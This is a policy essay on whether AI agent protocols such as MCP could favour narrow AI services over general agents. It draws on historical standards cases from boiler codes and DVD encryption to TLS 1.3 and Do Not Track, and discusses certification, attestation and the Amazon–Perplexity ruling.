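In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) refer to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and find that companies are unsure which to follow. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, which separates technical interoperability, which connects systems, from regulatory interoperability, which makes different sets of rules consistent. Public bodies have done most of their AI work on rules, while companies have built the connections. A standard meant to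 steer the industry would have to combine technical and regulatory interoperability, for example through a law that referred to a particular protocol.

### Attempts to put social aims into protocols

People from outside the industry have tried to give protocols a social purpose before. In 2017, Niels ten Oever of the free-speech charity Article 19 and Corinne Cath of the Oxford Internet Institute published RFC 8280, on human rights and internet protocols. (The IETF publishes its standards as RFCs, along with many documents that aren't standards.) They had interviewed engineers, watched working groups and studied existing protocols. They turned their findings into questions for designers, such as whether a protocol would work on a slow connection, whether it would reveal who was using it, and whether someone could use it to censor.

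RFC 8280 came from the IETF's research counterpart, so it is not a standard and designers don't have to answer its questions. In later doctoral research at the University of Amsterdam, Ten Oever studied what happened to such efforts and found that engineers shared a strong belief that networks should connect. They were therefore open to social aims that also helped networks connect, and resisted those that got in the way.

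Ten Oever found that engineers resisted proposals that would reduce the number of connections. If the people who write agent protocols think the same way, they may welcome better ways to identify an agent or protect a password, because companies connect their systems more readily when they feel safe. They may also resist a rule that stopped general agents from using certain services, since it would reduce the number of connections.

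The W3C's dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) was more direct because the objectors had votes. EME lets a web page play copy-protected video. The browser hands the encrypted video to a separate component that users generally can't inspect. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed it in 2012, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights charity, joined the W3C the following year and objected.

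The EFF was worried about laws that can make it illegal to break copy protection even for a good reason, such as finding a security flaw or adding descriptions for blind viewers. It eventually offered a compromise in which W3C members would promise not to use these laws against people with a legitimate purpose. The members didn't agree on a compromise, and Berners-Lee approved EME without one in July 2017. The EFF then gathered enough support to force the first appeal vote in the consortium's history. The EFF lost by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, and resigned when the W3C published the standard in September.

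Berners-Lee mainly argued that film companies would use copy protection whatever the W3C did, and that users were safer with it inside a browser than in a separate plug-in or app. The leading browsers already supported EME by then, so refusing to approve it would have affected the W3C's reputation more than it affected the web. MCP's maintainers would be in a similar position if they tried to restrict general agents. The specification has an open licence, so a large AI company could copy it, remove the restriction and ask its suppliers to use the new version.

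The critics of EME did win some privacy protections. The final specification has rules that limit how websites can use the system to track people, and users can clear the identifiers it creates. Those rules didn't threaten film sales, but the film companies feared that the EFF's promise would.

The W3C also has a clear success with a social aim. Disability organisations helped it write guidelines, first published in 1999, for making websites usable by people who are blind or have other disabilities. Many companies ignored the guidelines at first. But the organisations also won support from lawmakers, and the guidelines became much harder to ignore when governments, including in the United States and the European Union, built them into rules for public websites and government purchases.

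### Speed, working code and actual use

The best argument for letting companies lead is that their standards arrive while people still need them. MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation, came out on 26 January 2026, only 48 days after the AAIF's launch. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all added support. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance for allowing OpenAI and Anthropic, close rivals, to agree on one design. He chairs the foundation's board, so he has some reason to favor it, and the extension built on earlier work by OpenAI and independent developers. Still, an ISO committee would have struggled to agree on even the project's scope in that time.

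Company-led bodies also learn quickly whether an idea works. MCP's maintainers won't accept a proposal without a prototype, so they are less likely than OSI's committees were to approve something that nobody can build. When announcing Liguori's appointment, Soria Parra wrote that her experience would keep the specification "grounded in what client implementers actually need". This is sensible engineering, but it also gives the most weight to the needs of those who build clients such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are among the heaviest users of MCP.

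Surtani also argues that a project can adopt neutral governance easily while it is young, but that doing so is much harder later, because by then people have interests to defend. He cites the painful merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two projects for monitoring software, and thinks the trouble came from governance rather than technology. The same reasoning applies to safety rules. A requirement for human consent would have been very easy to add when MCP had one desktop app and a few servers, and it gets harder with every agent that works unattended.

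Companies do fix safety problems that put customers off. MCP often connects applications and servers with no prior relationship, and Nalley describes how attackers can exploit this by tricking users into granting access. The maintainers have been working on better ways to identify applications, registries of trusted ones and tests for compliance. A bank that wants to use agents will insist on protections like these. No customers yet insist on limits to what general agents can do, but a hospital, an insurer or a government department could do so by refusing to buy anything without them.

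## Whether standards have ever constrained what gets built

A company can usually ignore a standard it dislikes unless a buyer or somebody else insists on it. Anyone hoping to steer AI with a protocol should therefore ask whether a standard has ever stopped companies from building something they wanted to build, and what that took.

Seven well-known cases give a rough test of the claim that standards bind only when something else enforces them. In the first four, a government, a licensor, a large buyer or an app store owner had power over companies that broke the rules. The other three had little or no outside enforcement.

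### Boilers and state law

Steam boilers exploded often in nineteenth-century America. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 explosions in 1880, the year engineers founded the society. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) puts the total for 1880 to 1890 at more than 2,000. In March 1905, an old boiler at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded shortly after the factory put it back into temporary service. The boiler flew through three floors and the roof and knocked over a water tower. The building collapsed, and 58 people died.

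Voluntary standards already existed. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana*. According to Design World, its inspectors set high standards for building and checking boilers. But they had no authority over owners who didn't buy insurance.

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then had their own reason to want a common code, since each state might otherwise write different rules. ASME began work on its code in 1911 and published the first edition in 1915. States then wrote the code into law and sent inspectors to check compliance.

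The code excluded weak boilers by means of a formula. The highest pressure at which a cylindrical boiler could run was

*P* = (*S* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*)

where *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* the thickness of the plate, *E* the strength of the riveted joint as a share of the solid plate's, *R* the radius of the boiler and *F* a safety factor, normally 5. Take steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, half-inch plate, a joint 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches. The limit is (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) / (30 × 5), or about 147 pounds per square inch. An inspector with a tape measure and the steel's test certificate could check most of this.

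A manufacturer who wanted twice the pressure could use plate twice as thick. The code therefore made powerful boilers more expensive without forbidding them, and boilers in modern power stations run at far higher pressures than those of 1915. The code did largely forbid a cheap way of riveting the long seam of a large boiler, in which one edge of the plate overlapped the other. Cracks could grow unseen under the overlap, as one had in Brockton.

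The simplest way to avoid the code was to sell to customers in a state that hadn't adopted it. Such gaps lasted until at least 1998, when the US Chemical Safety Board began work. Argonne's *Compilation of Pressure-Related Incident Summaries* (2016) includes an appeal by the board's chairman for states to adopt ASME's pressure vessel code.

Catastrophic boiler explosions are now rare, but the accident figures don't show how much of this is due to the code. The National Board, an association of boiler inspectors, counted 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. These counts are higher than the 1880 figure, but they include failures well short of an explosion and cover many more boilers and pressure vessels. Better steel and welding would also have made boilers safer without a code, and factories replaced many of their steam engines with electric motors. The case for the code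 rests more on its content and on the inspections than on a comparison of accident figures before and after it.

### DVD players and the licence

In the 1990s, film studios were unwilling to put films on DVD unless the discs were hard to copy. The Content Scramble System (CSS) therefore encrypted the film on each disc. A player needed a key to decrypt it, and a manufacturer could get a key only by signing a licence. The DVD Copy Control Association later administered this licence for the film, electronics and computer industries.

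The licence covered more than decryption. Players had to respect region codes, which stop a disc bought in New York from playing in Paris, and they couldn't send an unprotected digital copy of the film to another device. Many customers would have liked a player that broke both rules. A manufacturer could easily build one, but it would lose the right to the key, which the player needed to play films.

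The encryption itself lasted about three years. In October 1999, a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs without a licence. He and his collaborators had benefited from a licensed software player whose key was poorly hidden. DeCSS spread around the world within weeks.

When encryption no longer prevented DVD copying, film studios turned to US law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits selling or distributing tools that break copy protection, even when the customer owns the disc. Studios used it in 2000 to stop the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS. In 2004, they used it against 321 Studios, which sold a popular program for copying DVDs and soon went out of business.

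Two later cases involved companies that had signed the licence. In 2008, RealNetworks released RealDVD, a program that saved a customer's discs to a hard drive and kept the copies encrypted. A federal court blocked its sale, and the company gave up in 2010. Kaleidescape sold expensive home servers that stored a whole film collection, so the owner could play any film without looking for the disc. It won at trial in 2007, lost on appeal and settled in 2014, a decade after the DVD association first sued.

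Music CDs, by comparison, had no encryption. Any computer could copy them, so Apple could build iTunes and the iPod around music that people already owned. No large company managed to keep an equivalent for DVDs on the market. Individuals still copied their films with free software, and some manufacturers sold players with a hidden menu that turned off the region code. The rule therefore did little to stop determined users, but it kept a useful kind of product out of ordinary shops until streaming made that product much less important.

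### Weapons and the buyer

The US Department of Defense often buys weapons that only the original contractor can upgrade or maintain. For 30 years it has also encouraged building aircraft and missiles from modules with open interfaces, so that another company can supply a better radar later. Congress then required major programmes that entered development after 1 January 2019 to use this modular open systems approach "to the maximum extent practicable", and later extended the requirement to other programmes.

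This is the closest of the seven cases to what supporters of narrow AI services want, since the rule favours products made of separate parts from competing suppliers. The buyer is also about as powerful as a buyer can be. The results have still been mixed. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, covers 20 programmes. Fourteen reported using the approach to at least some extent. None of the 20 had formally compared its costs with its benefits, and the department's policy did not explicitly require them to.

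The word "practicable" allowed the Navy to avoid a modular design when it extended the range of a radar-hunting missile. The programme decided that such a design wasn't practicable because it lacked the money, and officials couldn't remember whether anyone had done a business case. The Air Force is adapting the same missile, and its programme at first proposed little more than fitting the existing systems into a new shape. The service's acquisition leaders rejected that plan, required a modular design and provided the funding. The two programmes started with the same weapon but reached opposite conclusions about what was practicable, mainly because only the Air Force's leaders insisted on a modular design.

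The B-52 bomber's new radar shows how short-term budget pressure can override a long-term rule. The programme had planned a modular radar that could accept new technology through 2050 and beyond. After being told to save money by using an existing radar, officials estimated that a modular design would add $40 million to $60 million, and dropped it. They also worried that it would cause delays, but test failures and other problems delayed the radar by ten months anyway. Development and purchase may account for only about 30% of a weapon's lifetime cost, and saving money at that stage can make every later upgrade more expensive.

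Some programmes also reported using the modular open systems approach without fully applying it. Only four of the 14 that reported using it told bidders which components, at a minimum, had to be separable. The Navy's Constellation frigate, also among the 14, left the key elements of the approach out of its planning documents. In a wider 2025 assessment of weapons programmes, GAO found that most reported using modular open systems but few combined them with the other practices that would make them effective.

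The Air Force's weapons directorate had more success because it made one standard mandatory for all its new programmes. It supplied contract language, and tools to check that a system's interfaces would accept parts built to the standard. Air Force officials say companies now include the standard in bids to the Navy without being asked. Buyers can evidently change what suppliers offer, but they have to specify the standard, pay for it and test for compliance.

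Modular weapons are not supposed to be less capable, however. The Pentagon wants open interfaces because they should let it add new capabilities sooner.

### Android and the app store

Google publishes the source code of Android, its operating system for phones, and anyone may make a modified version, called a fork. But the code doesn't include Google's own apps, and the one phone makers wanted most was the Play Store. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €4.34 billion for illegal practices regarding Android mobile devices* (2018), the Play Store accounted for more than 90% of the apps downloaded on Android devices, and manufacturers considered it a "must-have".

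Phone makers had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement to get the Play Store. The agreement required their Android devices to meet Google's compatibility standard and pass a series of tests. It applied to every Android device they sold, including those without any Google apps, so a company that sold phones with the Play Store couldn't also sell one that ran an unapproved fork of Android.

Amazon looked for companies to make devices with Fire OS, its own fork of Android. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) recounts that six of the largest manufacturers refused, telling Amazon that such a deal would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Fire OS had other problems too. It lacked the Play Store, and a growing number of apps didn't work properly without Google's proprietary software. But the agreements deprived Amazon of the companies best placed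 to sell devices that used its system.

Google's stated reason was reasonable, since an app written for one phone might fail on another if every manufacturer changed Android in its own way. The Commission accepted that Google could set technical requirements for devices that carried its apps. It objected to the ban on also selling devices that didn't meet them, and gave Google 90 days to end the ban and two other practices intended to protect its search engine. A lower court struck out part of the decision and reduced the total fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026 (*The Court of Justice upholds Google's fine of around €4.1 billion*, 2026).

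The ban therefore lasted from Android's early days until at least 2018 in Europe. Companies could avoid it only by doing without Google's apps, as Amazon did with its tablets and manufacturers did in China, where the Play Store isn't available. After the Commission's decision, Google let manufacturers sell forks in Europe alongside phones with its apps, but no fork has since won a large share of European phones. The Play Store and the proprietary software may have been enough to keep forks out, even without the ban.

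This case supports the view that control of an essential product can enforce a standard. IBM couldn't keep specialists out even though it owned the interfaces of System/360, whereas Google had something that manufacturers couldn't copy. But the companies with that kind of control over AI mostly sell general agents. The judgment also suggests that a dominant company might lawfully require the services in its own directory to pass a test of narrowness, but would risk a fine if it forbade its suppliers to sell general agents elsewhere.

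### The IETF and wiretapping

Telephone companies have long built wiretapping features into their equipment, often because the law requires it. In 1999, engineers at the IETF who were designing standards for internet phone calls asked whether those standards should include wiretapping features too.

The leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a mailing list to discuss whether its standards should include wiretapping features. Nearly 500 people subscribed, and about a tenth of them posted. Twenty-nine people then spoke at a general meeting in Washington. In a show of hands there, few strongly supported wiretapping features and many opposed them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained. In *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804), the IETF (2000) announced that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when it wrote standards.

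The IETF's reasons were mostly practical. Countries have different laws, and an international body is the wrong place to write features for each country. A hidden way to copy messages also makes a system more complicated, which tends to create security flaws that criminals can use. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong. Its members disagreed, and it noted that a body that writes protocols is "not in a position to dictate" how people use them.

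The IETF's refusal has lasted for 26 years, but it hasn't stopped anyone from wiretapping the internet. The IETF's leaders had asked beforehand, in *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, whether some other organisation would write the specification if the IETF declined. Equipment makers and other standards bodies did so. Cisco, the largest maker of internet equipment at the time, published its own design for lawful interception in October 2004 and referred readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs are "vendor-specific". One of the designers was Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it adopted the policy. Baker (2005), in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, recommended the document on a mailing list where network operators were discussing new US wiretapping rules. This was consistent with RFC 2804, which had encouraged companies to publish their methods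 so that others could look for flaws.

The policy kept a feature out of the IETF's standards and out of the work its engineers did together, but companies still built it into products because governments required it and each company could add it without anyone else's help.

### The banks and TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, including customers' connections to online banks. Older versions allowed static RSA key exchange, in which the browser generated a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it to the server. Anyone who recorded the traffic and obtained the server's private key, even years later, could decrypt all of it.

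The IETF removed this method from TLS 1.3, published in 2018. The new version requires forward secrecy, so a stolen server key doesn't expose past conversations. Banks had come to depend on the old weakness. They copied their internal traffic to monitoring devices that held the private keys and checked it for fraud, malware and employee misconduct.

In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy asked the IETF's working group to delay the standard until it had a workable substitute for an older method that had been removed. He was writing on behalf of BITS, the technology arm of a lobby group representing about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson replied the same month, "My view concerning your request: no." He added that the method had been removed about a dozen drafts earlier and that the goal was to build a more secure internet. A few engineers thus turned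 down a request made for about 100 large companies, which would be less likely in a body where companies have votes.

The banks' next idea was to use TLS 1.3 in a way its designers hadn't intended. The idea relied on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the method that replaced RSA. Real systems use enormous numbers or elliptic curves, but small numbers show the principle. Both sides know the numbers 5 and 23.

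1. The server picks a secret number, say 15, and sends the remainder when 5¹⁵ is divided by 23, which is 19.
2. The browser picks its own secret, say 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8.
3. The browser raises 19 to the power of 6 and the server raises 8 to the power of 15. Both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their shared key.

An eavesdropper sees only 19 and 8. With numbers of realistic size, an ordinary computer can't work out the key from them. If the server then deletes its 15 and picks a new secret for the next connection, nobody can recover the key later. But if the server uses 15 every time and gives a copy to a monitoring device, the device can take the browser's 8 from a recording, raise it to the power of 15 and get the key. The browser can't detect this during a single connection, because it receives 19 either way.

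The EFF, which strongly opposed the idea, says the IETF discussed standardising this trick and declined. The banks then went to ETSI, a European standards organisation with more than 850 members. ETSI (2018) released the variant as "Enterprise TLS", or eTLS, citing "industry need". It said data centres had to troubleshoot, detect attacks and comply with the law, and that without eTLS some might stay with older, less secure protocols.

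The IETF (2018) complained to ETSI, mainly about the name eTLS. It conceded that ordinary TLS 1.3 browsers could connect to eTLS servers but argued that the reused key made eTLS a different protocol. In response, ETSI called the next version Enterprise Transport Security but kept the technique.

*TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman* (Gillmor, 2018) proposed that browsers refuse servers that reuse keys. Browsers could look for a notice that ETSI's design normally included in the server's certificate. But Popov, an engineer at Microsoft, pointed out that the specification let a server omit the notice "in some essential circumstances", and that being refused by browsers would probably count as one. Gillmor's proposal expired. A later edition of the ETSI standard, listed by GlobalSpec, describes a variant for cases where the client's operator learns about the inspection by other means.

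The banks eventually got much of what they had asked for inside their own data centres. Souppaya, Polk and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, describe servers that use a Diffie-Hellman key for a limited period while a separate system keeps a copy, with no change to the protocol. The company deletes the copy when it no longer needs the recorded traffic. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) tested several monitoring methods for the final version of the guide, with contributors from JPMorgan Chase and US Bank. NIST's *Now Available*, which announced the guide, presents it as a way for companies to move to TLS 1.3 and still monitor their own traffic.

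Yet the IETF has kept its position on static RSA and extended it. A company could keep using static RSA by staying with TLS 1.2, but *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) proposed discouraging it there too. The proposal became RFC 10015 in July, according to a copy of the official feed posted by canory (2026). A companion document, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Aviram, 2026), bars new protocols from using TLS 1.2.

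The removal of RSA key exchange from TLS 1.3 worked without a law or licence to enforce it because the method needs both sides. When a browser and a server use TLS 1.3, neither can request it, and a few companies make nearly all the world's browsers. A server can reuse a Diffie-Hellman key on its own, so the IETF couldn't prevent that. A protocol can exclude something that requires the other party's cooperation much more easily than something one party can do privately. A general agent's planning, memory and range of other jobs are all private in this sense.

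### Do Not Track

Advertising companies track people across websites to choose which advertisements to show them. Do Not Track was a simple standard for refusing this. A browser added a short line, "DNT: 1", to each request, and the website was supposed to stop tracking that user. US regulators endorsed the idea in 2010, Firefox added the setting in 2011, and the W3C set up a group to define the standard. In February 2012, an alliance of advertising companies promised at a White House event to respect the signal.

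The promise depended on few people using the setting. A few months later, Microsoft announced that its next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. The advertisers said they wouldn't respect a default because it didn't express a user's choice. In the W3C group, advertisers and privacy advocates couldn't agree on what "tracking" meant, and the advertisers' alliance left in 2013. Yahoo stopped responding to the signal in 2014.

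The W3C closed its Do Not Track working group in January 2019 because too few websites had adopted the standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year because an unusual browser setting can help a website recognise a user.

Global Privacy Control is better evidence about enforcement than the failure of Do Not Track, because it had nearly the same aim and the legal force that Do Not Track lacked. A group of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers launched it in 2020, and it is also a short line in each request. California had a law that gave people the right to stop companies from selling their data, and the state's attorney general treated the signal as a valid way to use that right. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included a failure to respond to the signal.

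Apple used its control of the iPhone instead. From April 2021, an app had to ask permission before it could track people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people declined. Apple could block an app from its store, so developers complied. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. As with Android, a competition authority objected to how the store's owner had used its power. France's authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025.

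### The seven cases side by side

| Case | What it excluded | Who wanted that | What enforced it | Ways round it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASME boiler code | Boilers with too little margin of safety | Engineers, insurers, state governments | State law and inspections | Selling in states without the law | Since 1915 |
| DVD licence | Players that copied films or ignored regions | Film studios | Control of the keys, contracts and copyright law | Free software, hidden settings | Since the 1990s, though the encryption failed in 1999 |
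| Modular open systems | Weapons that one contractor controls | Congress | Defence Department purchasing | Declaring it not "practicable" | Since 2019, with patchy compliance |
| Android agreements | Unapproved versions of Android | Google | Access to the Play Store | Doing without Google's apps | Until at least 2018 in Europe |
| RFC 2804 | Wiretapping features in IETF standards | Many IETF engineers | The IETF's own process | Company designs and other standards bodies | Since 2000 |
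| TLS 1.3 | Static RSA key exchange | Security engineers | The need for both sides to support it | Keeping TLS 1.2, reusing other keys | Since 2018 |
| Do Not Track | Tracking people who object | Privacy advocates, some browser makers | Voluntary promises | Ignoring the signal | Never took hold |

Standards usually bind only when something else enforces them. TLS 1.3 is a partial exception because the protocol's design provided some of the enforcement. Even with a legal duty and an enormous budget behind it, the modular weapons rule achieved less than it might have, because the people who had to comply also decided whether compliance was practicable.

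Enforcement also worked best where inspectors or software could easily check the rule. An inspector can measure a steel plate, and software can test whether a browser supports RSA key exchange. The terms "practicable" and "tracking" were open to interpretation, and the companies with the most to lose took full advantage of that.

### Better products that standards held back

Steering the industry away from general agents would mean holding back a class of product that can do more than the permitted alternatives and that companies expect to earn more from, not just excluding a dangerous or inconvenient design. Most of these cases did not involve holding back such a product. Boilers became more powerful under the ASME code. Modular weapons should be easier to improve than closed ones. The banks lost a cheap way to monitor their traffic, but not a line of business. RFC 2804 only kept wiretapping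 features out of a document. Do Not Track did threaten a very profitable business, and it failed.

Android's agreements excluded some products, but we don't know whether those products would have been better than the existing ones. Fire OS was mainly Amazon's version of Android. The agreements might also have prevented somebody from inventing a much better phone, but we can't compare existing phones with one that was never made.

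The DVD licence is the clearest example of a standard that held back more capable products. Kaleidescape sold servers that could hold a family's whole film collection, rather than a single disc, and customers paid a great deal for them. The licence, backed by copyright law, kept such products rare for more than a decade.

Supporters of narrow services could take some hope from this, but the circumstances were unusually favourable to the restriction. The studios owned films that every player needed, and they expected to lose money if the restriction failed, so they had a reason to pay lawyers year after year. It was also illegal anywhere in the United States to sell a way round the licence. And the forbidden products were worth far less to their makers than general agents are to AI companies. Nobody has comparable control over what general agents need. A group of banks, airlines and hospitals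 might come close if they refused to serve general agents, but each would then lose business to any competitor that accepted them.

Apple's tracking rule shows that the owner of an app store can hurt even a very large business, though perhaps not for long. Meta's revenue fell by about 1% in 2022 and rose by 16% in 2023, after the company rebuilt much of its advertising system to work with less data from other apps. Companies would make the same kind of effort to get around a restriction on general agents, and their engineers would have general agents to help them.

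These cases cannot show how often standards constrain products, because they are famous and therefore unlikely to be representative. People remember a standard when it leads to a lawsuit, a disaster or a public quarrel, which probably makes evasion look more common than it is. Thousands of standards rule out products, such as plugs of the wrong shape, without anyone objecting, and nobody writes their history. Many others failed so completely that nobody remembers them. The largest gap in the evidence concerns products that companies abandoned early because of a standard, since these usually leave no public record.

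A fairer test would draw its examples from a catalogue rather than from memory. Researchers could randomly select 200 standards that ISO and the IETF published in, say, 2005 and list every rule that prohibits something. They could then check how many products obeyed each rule ten years later and what would have happened to a company that broke it. They would also need to check whether anyone stood to make money by breaking each rule, because most of the rules would probably be ones nobody wants to break, and researchers would learn little about general agents from those.

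## Whether a protocol could tell a narrow service from a general agent

A standard that favoured narrow AI services would need a property that inspectors could measure, as boiler inspectors could measure the thickness of a steel plate. But programmers have spent half a century learning to build interfaces that hide how the software behind them works.

### Information hiding

The classic account of the principle is David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). It compares two ways of dividing up a small program that alphabetically lists every "circular shift" of each line of a text. Circular shifts are made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "Keep it simple" produces "it simple Keep", "Keep it simple" and "simple Keep it", in that order.

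In the usual design, each step was a separate module. One read the lines, one made the shifts and one sorted them. They all depended on how the lines were stored in memory, so a programmer who changed the storage format had to change every module. In Parnas's design, each module hid one decision from the others. The sorting module answered requests such as "which shift comes fifth?" It could sort the whole list beforehand or search for each item on request, and the rest of the program could not detect which.

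Parnas then criticised his own design for revealing too much, which he called a design error. It specified the order of the shifts, which no other module needed to know, and this ruled out some ways of building the program. Anyone writing a standard to keep general models out would have to make the same error on purpose, by specifying how a service works inside as well as what it returns.

A translation service takes a text and returns it in another language. Behind the interface, it could use a small network trained only on translations, a general model instructed to translate, or an agent that looks up legal terms online before answering. The supplier could switch from the first to the third overnight, and customers might notice only that the translations had improved.

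Callers are just as hard to classify. A request to translate a lease into Portuguese could come from a tenant, from a program that only handles leases, or from a general agent that is setting up a business in Lisbon. If the agent makes one call to each of 200 services, each owner has a record of only one request. Only the combined records would show the agent's breadth, and even they might not show its goal. A service can't recognise an agent by its habits either. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, explains that the same prompt can lead an agent to act differently each time.

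### What a restrictive standard could require

Researchers have already proposed most of the parts of a stricter standard. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) catalogues shared protocols and technical systems that sit outside agents and influence what they do. It compares these to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer without changing the drivers. The proposals are meant to help society adopt more advanced agents and manage the risks, but some could also be used to favour narrow services.

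The simplest requirement would be for each service to declare its one task and return answers in a format set by the standard. This would limit some services substantially. If an X-ray reader can return only one of five findings and a whole-number percentage, it has 5 × 101 = 505 possible answers. It can't return a business plan, whatever model it runs on, and software on either side can reject an answer in the wrong format. But a translation service has to return free text, which could be the answer to a question that somebody entered instead of text to be translated. A format check wouldn't catch this, so somebody would have to read the traffic.

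Limited permissions restrict the caller instead. A bank could give an agent a digital token that lets it read one account for an hour and spend at most €50. The bank checks the token at every call, so the limit works even if the agent misstates its purpose and no other company adopts the standard. Permissions are therefore probably the most dependable way to prevent harm at any one service. But they don't make the agent narrow, because an agent with a small permission at each of 200 services can still do many things. Capping an agent's total permissions would require a central register of everyone's permissions, which would seriously threaten privacy, and an agent could evade the cap by registering under several names.

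A standard could also ban lasting memory by requiring a service to delete what it has learned at the end of each job. Chan and colleagues list a protocol for forgetting confidential information among their examples. Such a rule would make it harder for a service to learn about its customers over time or pursue a project across several jobs. But the orchestrator could keep the notes itself and send the service whatever the next job required, much as MCP's hosts keep the conversation history. The rule would also be hard to check, because a service that secretly kept a copy of its records could give the same answers as one that had deleted them. An auditor would need access to the supplier's computers.

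Identity rules would establish who is responsible for an agent. Chan and colleagues say this involves confirming somebody's identity and linking it to the agent or its actions, as a licence plate links a car to a driver. The identity needn't be public, since an intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action. Linking agents to people would discourage fraud and make it harder for one person to pose as a thousand. *AI Identity* describes credentials that tie an agent to its owner and leave a trail that auditors can follow back to a person. A bank could check such a credential automatically to learn whose agent it was dealing with, but the credential wouldn't show how many kinds of work the agent did.

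Attestation provides evidence about the software itself. A chip in the supplier's computer signs a statement of what the computer is running, usually as a hash, a short code calculated from the program's files. If the supplier replaces the model, the hash changes, so attestation could reveal the overnight switch that the translation interface hides. The client's software can verify the signature if the client trusts the chip's maker. But the hash only identifies the files, and doesn't show what the model can do or whether the program passes difficult requests to a general model on another computer.

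Someone would therefore have to examine the service and certify the result. In Chan and colleagues' scheme, a certificate could state what data an agent collects, which tools it can use and how much autonomy it is allowed. The certifier could later revoke the certificate. It would apply to an instance, meaning the model together with one user's tools, memory and history, so a general model could be certified for one narrow job and not for another.

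An independent laboratory could measure how accurately a service does its job, but narrowness is harder to test. If the service refused all of 3,000 randomly chosen requests outside its declared task, the laboratory could be fairly confident that it answers fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests. A service that answered 1 in 1,000 would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a general model with a good filter would also refuse these requests, so passing would not show that the service is narrow.

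Training records would be much better evidence. A model trained only on chest X-rays can't draft a contract, and an auditor who could inspect a model's training data and process could certify that it was trained on nothing else. A protocol could then carry the auditor's signed certificate of a fact that no exchange of messages would have revealed. This criterion fits Aguirre's strict sense of narrow AI, but it would exclude the many specialised services that developers make by adapting general models, probably including most that work with language.

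### Refusing uncertified systems

Certificates exclude nobody unless services refuse to connect without them. Chan and colleagues suggest a milder system that warns people and agents not to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, as browsers flag websites without encryption. A standard could go further and require the software at each end to check for a certificate and refuse to connect without one. Whoever issued the certificates would then decide who could connect.

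Such a network would be hard to start. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for overseeing or undoing an agent's actions helps the first company that installs it. Like an ID, a certified-only network would depend heavily on others adopting it, because the first hospital to join would lose access to every supplier without a certificate.

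A general agent could also gain access through a certified narrow service. If airlines accepted bookings only from certified narrow travel services, the agent could ask one of them to book a flight, and the airline would receive a request from a narrow caller, as its rule requires. To prevent this, the travel service would have to refuse general agents too. But it serves the public, and it can't easily tell whether a request came from a person or from that person's agent.

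### Amazon and Perplexity

Agents that can operate ordinary websites don't need a protocol, and Stein found that browser tools were among the most downloaded tools that take actions. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", which would separate agents' traffic from other traffic at a service such as Airbnb so that the service could apply stricter rules to agents. But agents could avoid those rules by using the ordinary site, so its owner needs some way to block them there.

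Amazon has tried to do this in court. Its opponent, Perplexity, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser.

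In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction that kept Perplexity's Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction on 4 August, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Amazon had relied on a federal hacking law that applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and not a person, so the customer is the one accessing Amazon's computers. A claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason.

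The judges also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

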